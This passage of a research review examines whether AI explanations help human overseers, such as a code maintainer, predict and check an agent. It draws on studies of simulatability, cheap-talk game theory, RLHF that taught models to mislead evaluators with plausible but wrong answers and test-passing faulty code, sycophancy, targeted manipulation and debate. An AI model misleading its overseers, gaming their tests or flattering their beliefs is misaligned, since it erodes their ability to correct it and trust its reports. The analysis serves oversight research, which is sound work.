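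In a study with 100 people, even these improvements were hard to notice. Each participant had a three-round conversation about a topic that mattered to them, such as a crisis at work. In every round they blindly ranked replies from the original model and its modified versions. Among the versions of GPT-4o, people put Foresee and Reflect first 29.1% of the time and the unmodified model 21.9%, but the rankings as a whole did not differ significantly (p = .52), nor did they for Llama (p = .94). Gong and colleagues suggest that the models may already have understood people well enough for most of these conversations, or that methods designed for stories are poorly suited to live conversation.

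The study is good evidence that higher scores on theory-of-mind tests don't automatically make a model more helpful. It is less informative about whether a listener model improves learning. The users in the mathematics and coding tasks were simulated, and the researchers measured whether a conversation produced a good result, not what the user could do afterwards. The human participants judged the quality of the replies and did not have to learn anything. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B also date from 2024, and current models are far more capable.

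A model could also have excellent theory of mind and still have no information about the person it is talking to. In one of the study's examples, a user says only that they took photos at an art gallery. The original model invites questions, while the modified ones guess what the user might want to ask. The user may welcome such guesses, but the remark doesn't reveal whether they know anything about photography. Similarly, an agent that could work out where Sally will look could not tell that this maintainer believes in a one-minute recheck unless something she wrote or did suggested it. The helpdesk experts, by contrast, had not been trained to reason about minds but had four correct facts about each client.

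### Knowing more than the listener

More capable models might become better explainers even without special training. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, tested this with 118 people. Each person discussed with a language model how to solve a problem and then had to carry out the solution alone. This design measures what people learned from the conversation rather than what the model could have done for them.

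Models with higher scores on standard benchmarks tended to leave people better able to solve the problems, but the relationship was inconsistent, and some models fell far from the trend. Shi and colleagues conclude that passing on knowledge is a distinct ability that developers would have to work on separately. Similarly, on questions with a popular wrong answer, the science teachers who knew the right answer could name the pupils' usual mistake only about half the time.

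The study doesn't show that listener models explain why some explainers are better than others. A model that misjudges what people know could pass on little, but so could one that writes unclearly or gives people too little to do. Working alone on a problem after discussing it is also an easier test than working on a new one, as the psychology tutors' pupils found.

A study by Li and colleagues, reported in The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*, gives more direct evidence that models misjudge what people find difficult. Li and colleagues asked more than 20 models to estimate how hard exam questions would be for human candidates. The questions came from the American medical licensing exam, Cambridge English exams and the SAT, a test for university admission. Li and colleagues compared the estimates with real difficulty ratings by rank correlation,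 which is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

The models averaged less than 0.50. GPT-5 scored 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44, so a more capable model was not necessarily a better judge. On the medical exam, most models easily answered the questions that candidates failed most often. The models generally underestimated difficulty, much as the biology tutors assumed their pupils had understood.

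A model asked to play a weak, average or strong student kept giving correct answers, and its accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point. The same problem could affect an agent that tests its explanations on an imagined reader, because almost any explanation will seem clear to a reader who knows everything the agent knows. The simulated listener that successfully picked out good directions to hidden treasure was different because its designers had restricted what it could see.

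Combining the estimates of the 14 best models raised the correlation to 0.66, so together the models did have some useful information about which questions people find hard. Newer models may do better than GPT-5. A model that ranks questions badly could still have information about particular mistakes, because textbooks and research papers discuss many common misconceptions, such as the belief that the seasons depend on the earth's distance from the sun. The researchers suggest training models on students' real errors. That would give an AI explainer something like the knowledge that the better science teachers had.

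### The same experiment with an AI explainer

An experiment on overseers could combine the strengths of these studies by varying how much the explainer knows about a person and then having that person work alone. Saha and colleagues controlled what the explainer knew, but their listener was a language model. Shi and colleagues had people work alone afterwards, but compared models with one another, not explanations based on different amounts of information about the same person.

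Suppose a group of maintainers takes a short test on caching and permissions. The agent then explains the same verdicts to all of them, having seen either the maintainer's own results, someone else's results, no results, or a list of maintainers' most common mistakes. A week later, the maintainers judge new changes without the agent. If the list worked as well as the individual results, the developers could write it once and the agent would not need to know who was reading.

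Some of the agent's original verdicts should be wrong. Otherwise a maintainer who had learned only to agree with the agent might look as if she had learned to review code.

The experiment would need about 36 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true information and none, if true information helped as much as it did on the helpdesk. If the effect were half as large, each group would need about 140. The comparison with the list of common mistakes might need even more people, since the list could already provide much of the benefit.

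## Whether explanations help people predict what a model will do

The maintainers in that experiment would be learning to judge code, but they also need to learn about the agent itself, because someone who can predict which changes it will wrongly approve knows which of its verdicts to review. Most AI systems don't tailor their explanations to anyone in particular. If these explanations still let people predict a system's behaviour, then the system doesn't need a model of the individual listener for this purpose. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people make such predictions by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the model's output on changed inputs.

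### Reasons that sound right

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, it answered yes, because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. A reader would predict from this sensible explanation that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered no when asked.

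For each explanation, language models wrote new questions that it seemed to cover. Three crowd workers then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers discarded questions for which it implied none. On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, the implied answer matched the model's actual answer 77% to 84% of the time. On a second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer, the answers matched 85% to 93% of the time, but GPT-4 judged what the explanations implied instead of crowd workers.

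The researchers did not measure how well readers would have done without the explanation, so we can't tell from these figures how much it helped. Random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, and knowing the model's original answer might help a reader do better than that.

Some of the failures came from assumptions that readers added. Suppose a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect it to answer that pigs can use chopsticks. If the model doesn't count pigs as omnivores, it may answer that they can't without contradicting its explanation. In Tomasello's terms, the reader has wrongly assumed common ground with the model.

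The researchers also asked people to rate how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. Raters agreed with one another to some extent (their ratings had a correlation of 0.388, where 1 would be a perfect match), but their ratings had almost no correlation with how well the explanations helped people predict the model (0.012). Training a model to give explanations that people approve of may therefore make the explanations more appealing without making them more informative.

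*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (May 2025) extended the measure to news summaries and medical suggestions. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo split each explanation into separate points. Student annotators then checked whether those points appeared in the model's output for a new article or patient. They found 81% to 89% of the points in the summaries, depending on whether the model gave its explanation before or after its answer, but only 51% to 59% in the medical suggestions.

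Medical advice may be harder to predict because one detail can change it. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be advised to warm up properly, but if he adds that he has started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the advice might be to stop taking it. The method also worked less well here, since GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations, compared with 96% for summaries. Again, the study did not compare predictions made with and without explanations. Almost anyone would expect a news summary to mention the main event, so an explanation that the summary will do so can be accurate without teaching the reader anything.

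### What 28 people gained

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) compared how well people predicted GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. Twenty-eight student volunteers, most of whom used language models often, predicted its answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without the explanation and 63.4% with it, a difference of about 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence, on a scale from one to five, rose from 3.21 to 4.38.

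For an overseer, that combination could be worse than no explanation. A maintainer who feels much surer that she can predict the agent, but is hardly better at it, will probably review fewer of its verdicts.

The volunteers' comments suggest what went wrong. One reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, it would judge police officers to be in danger. The researchers call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic, because the detail that caught the reader's attention did not determine the model's next answer. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that clearly covered the new question.

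The researchers based some of the altered questions on Grice's maxims. To vary quantity, for example, they might change "Do all birds fly?" to "Do some birds fly?" People predicted 82% of the answers to questions of this type without an explanation and 84% with one. Other questions overturned an assumption, for instance by supposing that France had a president and no king. People did worse than a coin toss on these, predicting 36% of the answers without an explanation and 40% with one.

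Language models given the same kind of task seemed to benefit far more. Explanations raised the score of a weaker model, GPT-3.5, by about 30 points on average and that of a stronger one, GPT-4.1, by about 15. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to choose yes or no. This makes a large difference. In one set of questions, GPT-3.5 made a guess 57% of the time without explanations and 91% of the time with them:

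| | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 48% | 81% | 33 |
| Correct, out of those it answered | 84% | 88% | 4 |
| Correct, if it had tossed a coin for the rest | 69% | 85% | 16 |

The last row, calculated from the published figures, is the fairest comparison with people who had to guess. It still shows a much larger gain than the volunteers made. People and a model made the same prediction on only about 60% of the questions that both judged, so a model's success with an explanation is poor evidence that a person would succeed too.

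### Where explanations clearly helped

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues reported more encouraging results in February 2026. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is about to leave, based on short descriptions taken from real datasets. Five models, rather than humans, then predicted how the 18 would answer about similar people, whose descriptions differed in at most two respects. Four of the five were also among the 18.

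A reader who is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For GPT-5.2, the readers' average accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%:

(0.8205 − 0.7250) ÷ (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 ÷ 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

GPT-5.2's explanations therefore reduced the number of wrong predictions by about 35%. Across the 18 models, the normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

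Most of this benefit remained when the explanations came from other models. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. Mayne and colleagues take the 4.2-point difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders do not.

The averages also hide some bad failures. For 5% to 15% of the explanations, all five readers made the wrong prediction, although some might have been wrong without the explanation too. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car go straight on, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men. On moral dilemmas like this, the average normalised gain was only 6.0%.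 For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, it was −30.4%, so readers made 30.4% more mistakes with its explanations than without them.

The gain also depended on which model read the explanations. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, and that of the stronger Gemini 3 Flash rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. Qwen's gain was larger even as a share of the possible improvement, at 34% compared with 23% for Gemini. The comparison is rough because Gemini made far fewer predictions, but Gemini was more accurate without explanations than Qwen was with them.

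Explanations also reduced different errors in different readers. Without an explanation, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a changed answer in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20.4%. The model readers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tended to make the opposite error of repeating the original answer, and explanations generally reduced that too. The benefit of an explanation thus depends partly on the error the reader would otherwise make.

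### The same evidence in different forms

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared reasons that models wrote themselves with reports of which parts of a passage had most influenced their answers. They measured that influence by altering parts of the passage and seeing how the answer changed. GPT-5-mini then predicted how each of three small models would answer a different question about the same passage. Across 1,204 pairs of questions, the form of the explanation made a large difference:

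| What GPT-5-mini saw | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and words, in a fixed template | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reasons the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

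A stiff template containing one whole sentence helped much more than a fluent version of the same kind of evidence. This is another reason to doubt that we can judge how useful an explanation is by how good it sounds.

One case shows how step-by-step reasoning could help by describing the passage. The new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and GPT-5-mini at first guessed a date. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' short explanations helped readers more than their full reasoning did. Those readers already had all the facts about each patient or employee, and the reasoning was on average more than five times as long as the explanations.

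Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate the others from their answers and explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped it. The influential sentences that had helped GPT-5-mini did not reliably help the smaller model.

### Explaining odd behaviour

*Would this change your answer?*, from August 2026, set a harder test by asking models to explain behaviour that someone would not have expected. The researchers found and investigated it as follows:

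1. They collected 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picked out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent ran 5 to 15 experiments, each of which changed the prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.
4. Another model judged how well the experiments supported the agent's explanation.

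For example, Gemma 3 27B described code that produces random numbers from two inputs called "max" and "min". It said that the inputs 10 and 2 would give numbers from 2 to 9, but they give numbers from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had misled it.

Readers had to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. The researchers counted a change as making a difference if the behaviour's frequency moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it moved by 15 or less. The agent had selected even the changes that made no difference as promising enough to test, so readers could not dismiss them as implausible.

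Two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, explained their own odd behaviour. Five models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then made predictions from the conversation, with and without the explanation. Again, no people took part. Without special training, the two models gave explanations that did not improve the predictions.

The researchers next trained both models on tens of thousands of reports from the agent's investigations. Each report listed the causes of a behaviour and the experiments that supported them. After this training, the models' explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. The researchers attributed this drop in accuracy to confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

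Another of their tests shows that a model can learn to give the kind of explanation an investigator would give, even when that explanation is wrong. The models judged posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly, with a user's opinion added. When the researchers asked the trained Qwen3-8B why it had reached its verdict, it cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and 82% of the cases where it had not. Its explanation therefore gave readers almost no help in telling the two kinds of case apart. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had changed the verdict and 31% of the cases where it had not.

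Training the models just to answer yes or no about a proposed change worked much better. They became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 was when it read the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour equally well. This counts against the idea that Qwen3-8B was using information about itself that other models lacked, and suggests that an overseer could get such predictions from a separate system.

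### One explanation, two readers

A simple calculation shows how one explanation can help one reader and harm another. Suppose a reader is right in a share *a* of cases on her own, and the explanation points to the right prediction in a share *e*. She follows the explanation in a share *w* of cases and otherwise uses her own judgment, but can't tell when the explanation is wrong. Then:

gain = *w* × (*e* − *a*)

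With invented numbers, let the explanation be right 70% of the time and let both readers follow it in half of all cases:

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker reader | 60% | 65% | +5 |
| Stronger reader | 85% | 77.5% | −7.5 |

Whether this explanation is effective therefore depends on what the reader knows and how much she trusts it. A strong reader who knew how often the explanation was wrong could ignore it and do no worse, so the strong models in *Would this change your answer?* must have relied on the explanations too much. Sperber and colleagues hold that listeners check what they hear against what they already believe. The models had good grounds for their own predictions, but specific claims about experiments still misled them.

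*Do Models Explain Themselves?* and Mayne and colleagues both suggest training models to give explanations that help readers predict what the models will do. With a weak reader, this training would have rewarded the same explanations that misled strong readers.

Knowing more about the reader would not have made those explanations true, but it could have helped the explainer decide when to say nothing. The language-model teacher that Saha and colleagues studied faced a similar choice, and its student did worse when the teacher explained every question than when it explained only some. To make this choice, an explainer needs a rough idea of how often the reader is right without help and how often its own explanations are right. Only the first of these estimates concerns the listener, and it is a very simple listener model.

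The test may also underrate the trained explanations. The strong readers predicted so well from the conversation alone that only a very good explanation could have helped them. An explanation might also correctly identify one cause when the question concerned another. In cases with a single clear trigger, the trained models named it more often than the untrained ones. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because the same automated process produced both the training data and the test.

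### Looking inside the model

The same study tested whether tools that read a model's activations would help more than the model's own account did. Opus 4.8 made predictions using natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or "activation oracles", which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools made its predictions better than reading the conversation alone, and they didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

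The tools affected Opus's predictions, but they misled it often enough to cancel out the cases where they helped. The autoencoders' descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But when that part of the prompt caused the behaviour, the descriptions stated this explicitly only 0.6% of the time.

This is a problem for people who want overseers to rely on internal evidence instead of cooperative speech, because evidence the model did not write for overseers may still leave out the connection they need. But these tools have done better at finding things that models hide. If researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, for instance, the word may show up in its activations when nothing in the conversation accounts for it. In this study, by contrast, the cause was usually in the prompt, and the reader had to work out which part mattered.

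A model's written reasoning can also point to the wrong reason for its choice. Researchers gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and told it to choose two for a story. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses.

### Why the results differ

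The studies disagree partly because they asked readers to predict different things.

| Study | How the new case differed | Who made the predictions | Gain from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Altered yes-or-no question | People | 2 points |
| *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Altered yes-or-no question | Models | About 15 to 30 points, counting refusals as errors |
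| Mayne and colleagues | One or two facts about a person, or the people in a dilemma | Models | 4 to 11 points |
| Hong and Roth | Another question about the same passage | A model | −1 to 24 points, depending on form |
| *Would this change your answer?* | A change to the prompt behind odd behaviour | Models | None before training; mixed afterwards |

Mayne and colleagues chose cases where explanations were likely to help. For example, if a model cites a patient's age and the next patient differs only in age, the explanation bears directly on the prediction. The normalised gain fell when more facts differed at once. On questions about social stereotypes, which did not come from tables of facts, the gain was only 9.4% for one model and 2.9% for another.

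In *Would this change your answer?*, by contrast, models often had to explain their own mistakes. If Gemma had detected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading it, it might well have got the range right. When behaviour looks odd to an outside observer, its cause is also likely to be hard to guess.

Readers also started with different amounts of information. Those who saw a short description and a one-word answer had more to learn from an explanation than those who had a whole conversation. A small gain can mean that the explanation was poor, or that the reader could already work out most of what it contained.

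### What this means for a maintainer

Only one of these studies compared people's predictions with and without explanations. It used general-knowledge questions and GPT-4, an old model, so it doesn't show how much a maintainer would learn from a current agent's comments on code. The results with models as readers don't show this either, because they vary so much from one model to another.

The maintainer may also get better at predicting the agent over time. In her first week with it, she might predict 60% of its verdicts unaided, and explanations that are right 70% of the time could help her. After three months of watching it work, she might predict 85%, and the same explanations could make her predictions worse if she still trusted them as much. An experiment that tested her only in the first week would not detect this.

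She can protect herself by treating an explanation as a hypothesis to test. Suppose the agent says that it rejected a change because of stale permissions, but she suspects that it is reacting to the word "cache" in a variable name. She can rename the variable, leave everything else alone and resubmit the change several times, since the verdict may vary by chance. If the agent now usually approves it, stale permissions were not its whole reason. In *Would this change your answer?*, a full investigation of one behaviour cost only about $1 to $2. But some causes, such as the agent's suspicion that she is testing it, are much harder to remove by editing the code.

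## What a listener model does when the speaker's aims differ

Renaming a variable and resubmitting a change takes time, so the maintainer will probably test an explanation only when something about it makes her suspicious. An agent that knew her well might know how to avoid making her suspicious. Most of the evidence that knowing the listener helps comes from speakers who wanted the listener to learn, such as the helpdesk experts. But a speaker can know a listener well without wanting to help her. Economists have studied the extreme case, in which the speaker predicts the listener perfectly but wants her to do something slightly different from what is best for her.

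### Perfect knowledge, different aims

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The message itself has no direct effect on either side's payoff, and in the standard version nobody can check it. Each side correctly anticipates what the other will do, so the sender's model of the listener is as accurate as it can be.

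Suppose a coding agent has written a change, and the maintainer has to decide how much of it to accept without reading it. The agent knows what share is safe to accept, *m*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She wants to accept exactly that share. The agent wants her to accept a bit more, *m* + *b*, perhaps because its training rewarded it for getting code accepted. If she accepts a share *y*, their losses are:

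maintainer's loss = (*y* − *m*)²

agent's loss = (*y* − *m* − *b*)²

Exact, honest reports can't last in this situation. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in an article also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that if she accepted whatever share the agent named, the agent would do better to name *m* + *b*. If she subtracted *b* to allow for this, the agent would do better to add 2*b*, and so on.

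Vague reports can last. The agent can tell her which of several intervals *m* lies in, as long as it never gains by naming the wrong one. The number of intervals follows from a short argument:

1. When she learns that *m* is in a certain interval, her best choice is the midpoint.
2. If *m* is exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise it would misreport values close to the boundary.
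3. The share it wants at that point, the boundary plus *b*, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints.
4. This makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*.
5. With *N* intervals, these extra lengths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. The whole range has a length of 1, so 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

If *b* = 0.05, three intervals give 0.6, which is allowed, and four give 1.2, which is not. The agent can therefore send at most three distinguishable messages:

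| What the agent in effect says | Safe share | Share she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Little of this is safe | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Some of this is safe | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Much of this is safe | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The agent is most precise when it reports that little of its code is safe, because it has no incentive to understate how much is safe.

If *b* = 0.3, even two intervals give 1.2, which is above the limit of 1, so only one message is possible. The agent sends the same message whatever it knows, and the maintainer learns nothing. A better listener model could not help, because the agent already knows exactly how she will respond to any message. She can learn more only if the agent's aims move closer to hers or if she can check what it tells her.

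The agent loses from this too. With *b* = 0.05, its average loss is about 0.018. If it could guarantee honest reports, its loss would be 0.0025, so it would also gain from a way to make its claims credible.

The model assumes that the maintainer knows *b*, which a real overseer may not. If she believed an agent whose *b* was 0.05, she would accept at most 0.05 too much, which is a smaller error than the three vague messages usually leave her with. But if she believed an agent whose *b* was 0.3, she could accept nearly a third of a change that she should have read. Whether suspicion helps her therefore depends on how far the agent's aims differ from hers.

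### Training on people's approval

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training rewards the first model for outputs with high predicted ratings. The second model is a standard listener model, but it represents what people approve of, which can differ from what is correct.

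Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this difference affects human evaluators. They trained small models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, using two different sources of reward for the questions. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for an answer or ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

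| Task | Reward during training | Wrong outputs people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgments of arguments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users in general | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved.

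The programming task shows how training can exploit knowledge of the listener. Wen and colleagues first observed that people evaluating programs wrote about 2.4 simple tests for each, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). After training, the model's faulty programs could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazy.

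For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were really correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the question-answering results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original study's code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question. The model that supplied the reward was not given the passage at all. The trained model could rarely work out the correct answer, and the reward could not favour correct answers, so about all the model could learn was to sound plausible.

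Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain a model on the programming task, but they found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the experiment shows how strong this effect is in ordinary training.

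Given their criticism, the figures are a poor guide to what happens when a developer can reward correct answers, but they may be more relevant to an overseer who knows much less than the system does. Like the reward model that wasn't given the passage, she may be able to judge only whether an argument sounds right.

Models can also respond to individual users in ways that don't help them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports that training on simulated users' feedback can produce harmful behaviour targeted at particular users. A more familiar problem is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of seven model families by Wang and colleagues. When a user stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is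 X", the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average.

A sycophantic agent that detected the maintainer's belief in the one-minute recheck would agree with her that the recheck makes the change safe.

### How much tailoring adds to persuasion

Knowing more about a person does not necessarily make a speaker much more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. In most conversations, the model tried to persuade the person of a particular view. The researchers measured how far people's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation.

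In some versions, the model knew the person's starting opinion and the reasons they had given for it. In others, the researchers also used nine facts such as age and political party in the model's training or to select its replies. On average, tailoring of this kind added 0.43 points to the effect, and no method added more than one. Other factors mattered more:

- Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points, compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could.
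- Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in the training OpenAI gave them after the initial stage were 3.50 points apart.

The more persuasive setups also tended to be less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o relied on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other approaches. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

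These results are only a partial guide to explanation, because the study measured whether people changed their opinions. The questions were political and mostly had no correct answer, and someone can move ten points towards a view without being able to predict or do anything new. Participants also presumably knew enough about most of the issues to follow the arguments. An overseer may not, so an explainer has more to gain from knowing what the overseer knows, as the helpdesk experts did.

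### An honest explainer needs the same knowledge

Developers might try to protect overseers by keeping information about them from the agent. But an honest agent needs to know about the maintainer's mistakes to correct them. A dishonest agent could use the same knowledge to decide what to leave out, much as Saha and colleagues' teacher could use the same estimate to help or harm its student.

Withholding the information might also do little to protect her. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, models given no information about a person were almost as persuasive as models that had some. Wen and colleagues' models misled evaluators without any information about them as individuals. But results from political conversations of about nine minutes may not apply to an agent with months of records about one overseer, and the work on targeted manipulation is a reason for caution. A sensible compromise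 would be to give the agent what it needs to explain well, such as her results on a quiz about caching, and withhold what would mainly help it please her, such as her ratings of its past explanations.

### Claims she can check

The maintainer may learn a great deal from the agent even when it does not share her aims, if it can't lie without being caught. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with one that began with work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold information but not lie about it. Such a speaker may end up revealing everything, which is a well-known result.

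Suppose the agent wants its change approved. It can report how many of the 40 tests failed, which the maintainer can check against the log, or say nothing. If she takes silence to mean that all 40 failed, an agent with fewer than 40 failures does better to report the number. Only an agent with 40 failures gains nothing by reporting, so she learns the number whether or not the agent reports it.

This works only if she knows that the agent has run the tests and she treats its silence as bad news. A listener who assumes that the speaker is cooperative instead takes silence to mean that nothing failed. It also works only for facts in the log. The agent could report every failure and still have written code with a fault that none of the tests would find.

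In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the evaluators ran real tests and got true results, but training had favoured programs that passed tests of that kind. The maintainer is therefore safer if some of her tests are unlike those used in the agent's training. Other people, or programs that the agent's developers do not control, could supply these tests.

### Finding out what the speaker is like

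If the maintainer doesn't know how far the agent's aims differ from hers, she could try to learn this from experience. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for one of two answers. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others. They then measured how often it persuaded each group in the fifth.

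| | Chatbot had been right | Chatbot had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People did not see the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers learned which chatbot to trust. People who didn't see them found the two chatbots about equally persuasive (the difference between 38% and 48% was not reliable), even after four conversations in which one chatbot argued for falsehoods.

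The first experiment used students and questions that many people get wrong, so the participants had little chance of noticing the errors themselves. An experienced maintainer would notice more, but an overseer often needs an explanation because she can't judge the answer alone. The study suggests that an agent's track record will protect her only if she learns whether its verdicts were right, which may take months for some of them.

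### Hearing the other side

An overseer can also hear from a second speaker who argues for the opposite verdict. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise very capable AI systems. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. If one model leaves out a failed test, the other has a reason to mention it.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate with 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. The participants judged factual claims about the disease with help from either two opposing models or a single model that was right half the time. Participants could question the models, which cited sources.

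*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent study of 507 people across five experiments. In each debate, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of a claim about a little-known scientific or technological development, with three short turns per side. Both studies compared people's answers before and after they heard the arguments.

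| Study | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, the single adviser did the most harm to people who had started with the right answer. When the adviser wrongly contradicted them, only 49.3% kept their answer. Advisers persuaded people more often when they were right, changing the minds of 74.7% of those they corrected.

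Carro and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement after a debate (p = .028), but it left people only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The two groups also started from different levels. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance (p ≈ .25). Combining several judges' answers, with more weight for the confident ones, gave a higher accuracy of 65.3%.

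Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to new questions. Another group heard a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who judged the claim they had heard debated. The researchers take this as evidence that the benefit transfers, but the true figure could plausibly be between 49% and 67%, so the result doesn't rule out guessing. For now, there is better evidence that debate helps people reach a verdict than that it helps them understand the subject.

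Using a weaker model as the judge did not reliably work. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

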